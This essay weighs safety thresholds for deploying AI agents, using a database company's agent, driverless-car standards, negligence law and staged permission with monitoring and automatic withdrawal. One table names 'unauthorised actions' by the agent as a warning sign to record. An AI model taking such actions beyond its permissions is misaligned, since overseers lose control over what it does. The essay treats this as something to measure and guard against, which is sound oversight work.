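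This is a good argument for measuring assisted people directly and for not banning an assistant because of its score alone. But it applies only where a person remains involved, which is the situation Radpour discusses. If the AI works alone, nobody catches its mistakes, so its own error rate is the one that matters. It misses 30% of hazards, which is better than the tired researcher's 50% but worse than the rested researcher's 20%, and much worse than the 6% that a rested researcher and the AI would miss together.

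The danger is that a company will test an agent and a person working together and then remove the person. At the database company, removing the person would raise the rate of harmful errors from 5 to 8 per 10,000 changes.

An agent without a human partner is still part of a larger system with access limits, backups and monitoring. The company should count the harm that gets past these safeguards, because that is the harm customers suffer. During the test, it should also give engineers any of these safeguards they would have at work. If only the agent works with restricted permissions, a good result may be due to the restrictions, and it will no longer apply if the company lifts them.

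### What the database company should record

A sound comparison at the database company would take place during the day, when the agent would replace engineers with AI assistants.

| What to record | At the database company |
|---|---|
| Comparator | Engineers on normal duty, with their experience, working hours and usual AI assistants |
| Assignment | Each new change goes at random to the agent or an engineer, before anyone judges its difficulty |
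| Versions and access | The exact agent and assistant models, their instructions and their permissions |
| Harm | Errors that damage data despite the backups, with their severity |
| Other warning signs | Unauthorised actions and near misses, by both the agent and the engineers |
| Detection | Database logs and reviewers who don't know who made each change, with some planted errors to test the reviewers |
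| Exposure | Every change started, including those that the agent abandoned |
| Repeated failures | Which errors share a cause, so that one flaw doesn't look like many independent results |
| Human effort | Time that engineers spend making, checking and repairing changes |
| Margins | At most 1.5 times the engineers' rate and 2.5 additional errors per 10,000, both fixed before the test |

If the agent and the engineers each made 5 harmful errors per 10,000 changes, the company would need about 512,000 changes to have a 90% chance of meeting the ratio margin. At 5,000 changes a week, that would take two years, by which time both the agent and the assistants would be out of date. Several companies that use the same agent could pool their results if they defined harm in the same way and reported each company's figures separately.

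The agent's true rate in this example is 8, so a test of that size would find about 205 harmful errors by the agent and 128 by the engineers. The risk ratio would be 1.6, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.0, and the agent would fail both margins. It could still be the safer choice at night, when it would replace an unaided junior engineer, but the company would have to test that separately.

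## Should the bar rise as people improve?

Before the database company bought AI assistants, its engineers caused 10 harmful errors per 10,000 changes, so an agent that caused 8 would have been an improvement. With the assistants, the engineers cause only 5. If the company had already approved the agent, it would now have to decide whether to keep it.

### Four policies

The company could choose between four policies:

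- A fixed bar stays at the rate people had when the company set it.
- A rising bar tightens whenever people improve and never loosens.
- An absolute ceiling limits the agent's rate of harm however well people do.
- A ceiling with a relative test requires the agent to stay below the ceiling and also to be no worse than people are now.

The table shows the highest rate each policy would allow, in harmful errors per 10,000 changes, with a ceiling of 12 and no margin.

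| Situation | Engineers' current rate | Fixed bar | Rising bar | Ceiling | Ceiling with a relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI assistants | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| With AI assistants | 5 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| With better assistants | 3 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| After a faulty assistant update | 15 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

An agent that causes 8 errors per 10,000 passes the fixed bar and the ceiling in every row, even when engineers with better assistants would cause 5 fewer. It fails the rising bar in every row except the first. Rejecting it after the faulty update is a mistake, because the engineers then cause more errors than the agent does. The agent passes the ceiling with a relative test only when it is safer than the engineers it would replace.

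The ceiling also catches serious flaws that the agent shares with the engineers' assistants. Relative tests can miss these flaws because they raise both error rates. But a ceiling can also block an improvement. An agent that causes 13 errors per 10,000 would be safer at night than the unaided junior engineer, who causes 14, but the ceiling would still exclude it.

### GAMAB, ALARP and MEM

Safety engineers chose between relative and absolute limits long before AI agents existed. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) lists several of their rules.

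GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) comes from French railways and requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. It is a relative test without a margin, and its bar rises if "the existing system" means whatever people use today. Because the comparison is overall, a gain on one hazard can make up for a loss on another.

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is a British rule that requires a company to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a harmful database error costs $20,000 on average, and an extra check costs $1 per change. Over 100,000 changes, the check costs $100,000. If it prevents 20 errors, it saves $400,000, and the company has to add it. If it prevents only one, it saves $20,000, and someone has to judge whether a cost of five times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. ALARP gets stricter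 as precautions get cheaper, even if people don't improve. But a system can meet it and still be very dangerous if nobody knows a practical way to make it safer. British nuclear regulation therefore combines ALARP with an upper limit on risk.

MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 per year and allows a new system to add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000. Koopman's figures put US road deaths in 2019 at 11 per 100,000 people, so if driverless cars did all the driving, they would have to be 11 times as safe as people to meet this limit. MEM doesn't depend on how well people drive, but it applies to each system separately, so twenty systems that each used their full allowance would double a child's risk of death.

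### The case for a rising bar

People should not have to bear harm that an available alternative would avoid, even if they used to bear more. If the database company makes a million changes a year with an agent that causes 8 errors per 10,000, its customers suffer 300 more harmful errors than they would with assisted engineers, though fewer than engineers used to cause.

Marco Conner makes a similar argument about driving in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), comparing the "safer than humans" standard to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. A fixed bar also gives developers little reason to keep improving. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) supports allowing cars that are safer than the average driver, but warns that manufacturers may then make them only as safe as the rule requires.

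The argument depends on what counts as available. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) object that claims about the lives driverless cars will save have crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. A city might prevent more deaths with lower speed limits than with robotaxis. That is a good reason not to treat driverless cars as the only remedy, but a safety test for one vehicle can't determine a city's whole transport policy. For a single task, the available alternative is the best option the people at risk could realistically have now.

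### The case against

A rising bar can delay useful systems. If a developer needs two years to build and test an agent, and engineers improve from 5 to 3 errors per 10,000 in that time, an agent designed to match the old rate will miss the bar when it is finished. The next one may fail for the same reason. Developers may then give up on the task, including in places where people are still much more dangerous than the agent.

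The limit can also move by chance. Suppose the company measures 50 errors in 100,000 changes by assisted engineers. Their true rate could be anywhere from about 3.7 to 6.6 per 10,000, so a limit of 1.5 times their rate could be from 5.6 to 9.9. If the company reset the limit every month from a sample this small, the agent could repeatedly gain and lose permission even if neither its true error rate nor the engineers' changed.

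Withdrawing an approved system may hurt the people who still depend on it. A charity without engineers doesn't benefit from better assistants at a large company, and if it lost its agent, no one would install its security updates.

Many developers sell both assistants and agents. If a better assistant raises the bar for a developer's own agent, the developer has a reason to hold the assistant back. Testers could reduce this problem by giving people the best assistants commonly used in the job, whoever makes them, when they measure the human baseline.

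### RAND's model of early and late deployment

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from a 2017 model by Kalra and Groves at RAND. They examined 500 scenarios that varied in how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how quickly those cars improve and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND illustrates the results with two cases.

| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
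| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

*The Enemy of Good* compares deploying autonomous cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions the report explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early deployment was better in "nearly all conditions", according to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

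In a simplified calculation, the cars' later improvement saves far more lives than their 10% advantage at launch. Suppose 40,000 Americans would die on the roads each year without driverless cars, and that adoption and safety rise steadily to the levels in the table. Early deployment then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and late deployment about 430,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes that traffic grows, but their ratio is similar. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years. If the cars stayed only 10% safer, early deployment would save about 96,000 lives, and waiting for nearly perfect cars would save far more.

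If human drivers became 2% safer each year and the driverless cars didn't improve, even the 10% advantage would disappear in just over five years, and the cars would then be more dangerous than people. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) let users choose how quickly ordinary cars become safer. The model calculates what follows from a set of assumptions, and Kalra and Groves stress that it does not predict this rate or any other input.

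Supporters of early deployment add that a short delay can have a large effect. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that if deployment starts a year later, driverless cars will also be everywhere about a year later. In its simplified calculation, the delay eventually means losing a year of the full benefit, or nearly 29,000 lives.

### Replies to the model

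RAND's result depends on cars improving mainly through widespread deployment. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that waiting might cause few extra deaths if cars could improve rapidly without it, but considers this implausible. Waymo's record makes such improvement more plausible. In the Swiss Re study, its cars had far fewer insurance claims than human drivers over 25.3 million driverless miles. Americans drive more than 100,000 times that distance in a year. Waymo needed many years of development, and its cars drove in only a few cities. But a small fleet evidently can become much safer than human drivers, so a strict bar for mass deployment may cause fewer extra deaths than the model suggests, if it still allows small fleets.

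Koopman and Widen object that early deployment can expose today's road users to more risk for the benefit of future ones. The objection is weaker if the cars are safer from the start, because today's road users then also benefit on average. But nobody can confirm a 10% reduction in deaths until a large fleet has driven for years. Kalra and Groves also note that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety.

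Kalra places the right threshold for selling driverless cars somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She sets it above slightly better because a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than a cautious start. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) attributes the slow adoption of driverless cars partly to people's belief that they are better drivers than average. If that is right, informing people about the risks of human driving might reduce the harm from delay without lowering the safety bar.

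### Ten times safer, and never worse

In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people who were bereaved or whose relatives were seriously injured in crashes, proposed a much stricter standard. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* calls it the Gain & Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, a driverless system would have to meet two conditions:

- Gain: its rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at most a tenth of human drivers' rates, averaged over all the conditions in which it may drive and weighted by how much it drives in each.
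- Guard: none of these rates is higher than the human rate in any single operating area, meaning a set of roads, weather and times of day for which the system has permission.

The Guard condition prevents a company from using a good average to hide poor safety in one area. Suppose a fleet drives 98% of its miles on city streets, with 5% of the human crash rate, and 2% on freeways, with 150% of it. If the human crash rate is the same on both, the fleet's average is 7.9% of that rate, making it more than 12 times as safe as human drivers. The fleet meets the Gain condition even though it crashes 50% more often than people on freeways.

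The proposal has five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators decide when a company may advance. The example thresholds for supervised pilots are two and four times as safe as human drivers, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by a contributor to the proposal. Cars could therefore learn on public roads before they were ten times as safe, which answers much of RAND's argument. The tenfold standard would rise over time towards a hundredfold. Streetsblog USA defends that goal by pointing to commercial aviation, which it estimates is up to 1,000 times as safe as driving per passenger-mile.

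Waymo meets the tenfold standard only for the most serious crashes, although Changing Lanes considers the standard realistic on the grounds that Waymo already meets it. Waymo's September 2026 figures show about 19 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, but only 5.6 times fewer crashes with any injury. IIHS found about three times fewer crashes of the kind people would report to police. Waymo would therefore qualify for a pilot, but not for full deployment if regulators applied the tenfold standard to each measure separately.

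### Can anyone measure "never worse"?

The main objection in the Changing Lanes review is that deaths are too rare to compare in each operating area. Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles. If a company drove 5 million miles in each of 20 areas, a single death in one area would make the rate there 20 times the human average. Yet a fleet as safe as people would have a 63% chance of at least one death somewhere, and a fleet ten times as safe would still have a chance of about 10%. Regulators who read the Guard condition literally would often reject good systems because of bad luck, but the condition would protect nobody if they dismissed every such death as chance.

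Safer cars are harder to judge by deaths because they cause even fewer of them. Smaller areas also leave fewer deaths to count, so a company and its regulator could argue endlessly about where to draw the boundaries. Changing Lanes suggests that American states agree in advance on a common list of operating areas and on how much driving each needs before anyone judges its results. It also suggests judging each area by more frequent events, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations that hurt nobody.

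The second suggestion makes the test practical. If human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 10 in 5 million. A fleet that had 2 over the same distance in the same area would have an upper confidence bound of about 7, so it would be demonstrably safer than people on that measure. It could still have a higher death rate, so regulators should investigate each death even when there are too few to compare.

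The proposal already includes a rule of this kind for traffic violations. Regulators could review, suspend or revoke a company's permission if its cars kept passing stopped school buses or blocking crosswalks, even if nobody was hurt. These events are easy to count, and regulators don't have to wait for a death to act.

### When an average hides who gets hurt

Risk can also move from one group to another within the same area. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the danger to pedestrians. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022. Tripling that number would mean about 22,600 deaths, compared with roughly 40,000 road deaths of all kinds today. If nobody else died, the robotaxis would save about 17,400 lives a year, but people too poor to use them would be in much more danger.

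Koopman and Widen argue that an automated driving system must reduce total deaths to be acceptable, but that this isn't enough. They would also reject a system that moves risk onto a vulnerable group or drives in ways that would be negligent for a person. They cite a European Commission ethics report which recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. Other industries already give some groups extra protection. Koessler and colleagues report that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

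Koopman therefore proposes several thresholds and requires a system to meet all of them, so that success on one can't offset failure on another. Once a system does, there is no reason to delay it further. In the 2023 talk, he instead said that driverless cars should be 100 times as safe as people, with one factor of ten for uncertainty and another for the redistribution of risk. Testing for redistribution directly makes more sense than demanding a large average improvement and hoping that it protects everyone.

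The same thing could happen at the database company. Suppose engineers cause 5 errors per 10,000 changes, whatever the customer's size. An agent causes 13 for small customers, who account for a tenth of the changes, and 3 for the rest. Its average is 4, so it looks safer than the engineers, but small customers suffer more than twice as many errors as before.

Group limits also have drawbacks. Checking many groups makes a false alarm more likely, so the company should name a few in advance. Koopman and Widen also accept that refusing to transfer risk may reduce the total benefit. In the robotaxi example, a strict refusal would protect pedestrians but give up the chance to save 17,400 lives a year, which is a very large loss. A company usually has better options, such as keeping its cars away from crowded streets until it has fixed the problem.

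### What negligence law expects

The standard of care in negligence law already rises with technology. A person is negligent if they take less care than an ordinarily prudent person would in the same circumstances, and those circumstances include the precautions available at the time.

The classic American case concerns the tug *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 it and another tug were towing coal barges along the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

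If AI assistants are cheap and halve the rate of harmful errors, a court could apply the same reasoning to a company that doesn't provide them. The company couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors' engineers also worked without AI. At night, the agent looks safe because it is compared with a junior engineer who has no assistant. If an assistant would halve the junior's error rate from 14 to 7, the agent, at 8, would no longer be the safer choice. A company shouldn't get credit for an agent that beats a human error rate the company could easily have reduced.

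Courts usually give more weight to professional custom in medicine than they did to custom in towing, so AI may become part of the legal standard for doctors only after many of them use it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law will require doctors to use machine-learning diagnosis once it clearly outperforms them. They worry that this would push doctors out of diagnosis and eventually lower its quality, and they suggest changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved. Abbott goes further in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), arguing that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge people by the standard of a computer.

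These arguments apply only to precautions that work, and AI assistance has not helped doctors with every task. A new tool should therefore raise the legal standard only for tasks where there is good evidence that it reduces harm.

Meeting a statistical threshold also doesn't excuse a particular act of negligence, because whether an agent may operate is a separate question from whether a victim is owed compensation. Koopman and Widen point out that a person who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty if they then kill someone. They would likewise hold a manufacturer responsible when its computer driver runs a red light, even if its cars have halved the death rate.

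### Permission in stages

A regulator who is unsure how safe an agent is can start with a small or closely supervised deployment. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026, allowing an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

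A physician approves each prescription during the first stage, so the AI is not yet an agent. If the physician finds no harmful mistakes in 100 patients, the rule of three puts the rate below 3%. If there are still none after 500, the rate is below 0.6%, or 60 per 10,000. That could be enough for mild acne treatments but would be far too weak for drugs that can kill. The number of patients determines how much evidence the physician will have at each stage, and the regulator also needs to set how many mistakes would stop the pilot.

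*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) defends a related approach, in which a company could deploy a car with less initial certainty about its safety if it did a reasonable amount of testing, followed sound engineering practice and accepted stricter monitoring afterwards. This avoids waiting for hundreds of millions of test miles. But it works only if the regulator can stop the cars quickly, since monitoring alone doesn't protect anyone.

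*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a way to give software agents permission in stages, one skill at a time. An agent first observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone. It needs both good results and a person's authorisation to move beyond drafting, but it loses permission automatically if its quality falls. Making permission harder to gain than to lose is sensible, because wrongly suspending an agent wastes time, while a dangerous agent that keeps running causes harm until someone notices.

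The details of Weber and Taneja's promotion rule need work. They measure quality partly by how often reviewers correct the agent, but they acknowledge that few corrections may mean the reviewers have stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting errors to check. Their formula also requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correction could never advance. Their small pilot measured the quality of answers, not whether the rule selects safe agents.

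### Re-measuring, expiry and systems already in use

A rule for updating the bar should specify when to measure people again. If engineers' error rate falls by 10% a year, a fixed limit set at 1.5 times that rate will be 1.67 times their current rate after one year and 1.85 times after two. Measuring more often keeps the limit current but leaves less data for each measurement. A company can tighten the limit on a published schedule, so that developers have time to prepare, and only when the data clearly show that people have improved, so that chance moves the limit less often.

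If an agent's permission has an expiry date, the developer has to show that the agent is still good enough, instead of the regulator having to find evidence to withdraw the permission. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, a new medicine's first authorisation lasted five years. To renew it, the company had to apply, and the regulator reassessed the medicine's benefits and risks. AI agents change much faster than medicines, so they need shorter permissions, and a new underlying model should trigger a review even if the old permission hasn't expired.

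When people improve, an approved agent may fail the relative test even though it is as safe as when it was approved. Whether to remove it immediately depends on who would take over its work. Suppose the database company makes 5,000 changes a week and needs six months to hire enough engineers. Over those 130,000 changes, an agent that makes 8 harmful errors per 10,000 changes would cause 39 more errors than assisted engineers would. But unaided juniors, who make 14 per 10,000, would cause 78 more than the agent. If the juniors would take over, a grace period is justified, provided that the agent is still below the ceiling and the company actually hires the engineers.

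### A complete threshold for the database company

The company could combine these ideas in one rule, which it would publish before testing:

1. **Comparator.** In each setting, compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the work, using their normal tools. If nobody would do it, compare the agent with the harm of leaving the work undone.
2. **Ceiling.** The upper 95% confidence bound on the agent's rate must be below 12 harmful errors per 10,000 changes, a limit that customers have accepted in their contracts.
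3. **Relative test.** The upper bounds must also show that the agent causes less than 1.5 times as many errors as the comparator, and fewer than 2.5 additional errors per 10,000. Where people do the work, the company assigns changes at random between them and the agent.
4. **Groups.** The company reports results separately for small customers and for customers with old records. It restricts the agent if harmful errors and near misses together are clearly more common for either group than they are with the comparator.
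5. **Stages.** An engineer approves each of the first 1,000 changes, and four or more harmful proposals end the trial. Engineers then review every change within a day until the agent passes the other tests. After that they check a random sample, with some planted errors.
6. **Renewal.** Permission lasts two years. The company keeps assigning some changes to people so that it can measure them again, and gives six months' notice before tightening a limit. A new model returns to the review stage.
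7. **Withdrawal.** The agent stops automatically if continuous monitoring indicates that it has exceeded the ceiling. If it fails only the relative test, the company has up to six months to move the work to a safer alternative.

The limit of four harmful proposals would wrongly end the trial of an agent with a rate of 8 about 1% of the time, and would end the trial of one with a rate of 50 about 73% of the time. The two-year permission is a compromise. The company makes about 260,000 changes a year. If it split them equally between an agent and engineers who both had a rate of 5, a year of data could reliably rule out only ratios of about 1.8 or higher.

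The next table applies the rule to the agent at 8 per 10,000, using true rates.

| Setting | Comparator | Comparator's rate | Agent's limit | Is the agent allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime changes | Engineer with an AI assistant | 5 | 7.5 | No |
| Night changes | Junior engineer without an assistant | 14 | 12 | Yes |
| Night changes, after the company provides an assistant | Junior engineer with an assistant | 7 | 9.5 | In principle |
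| Urgent security updates that nobody is free to install | Leaving the update uninstalled | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Tidying column names that nobody would otherwise change | Leaving the names alone | 0 | 0 | No |

At night, the ceiling is the hardest part of the rule to meet. The agent would need about 68,000 changes to have a 90% chance of showing that its rate is below 12. Once the junior has an assistant, the agent's true rate is still within the limit, but proving it would take about 700,000 changes on each side. In practice, the agent would lose its permission at renewal, which is good because the junior with an assistant is safer.

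The company might still find a daytime use for the agent. Suppose the agent's average of 8 errors per 10,000 changes comes from 2 per 10,000 on routine changes and 62 per 10,000 on difficult ones, which make up a tenth of the work. If assisted engineers cause 2.5 and 27.5, the agent causes slightly fewer errors than they do on routine changes and more than twice as many on difficult ones. The company could limit the agent to routine changes if it had a reliable way to identify them beforehand. Showing that the agent meets the ratio margin on routine changes would take about 480,000 of them, roughly two years of work for one company, so the company would need to pool its results with others or keep reviewing the agent's changes in the meantime.
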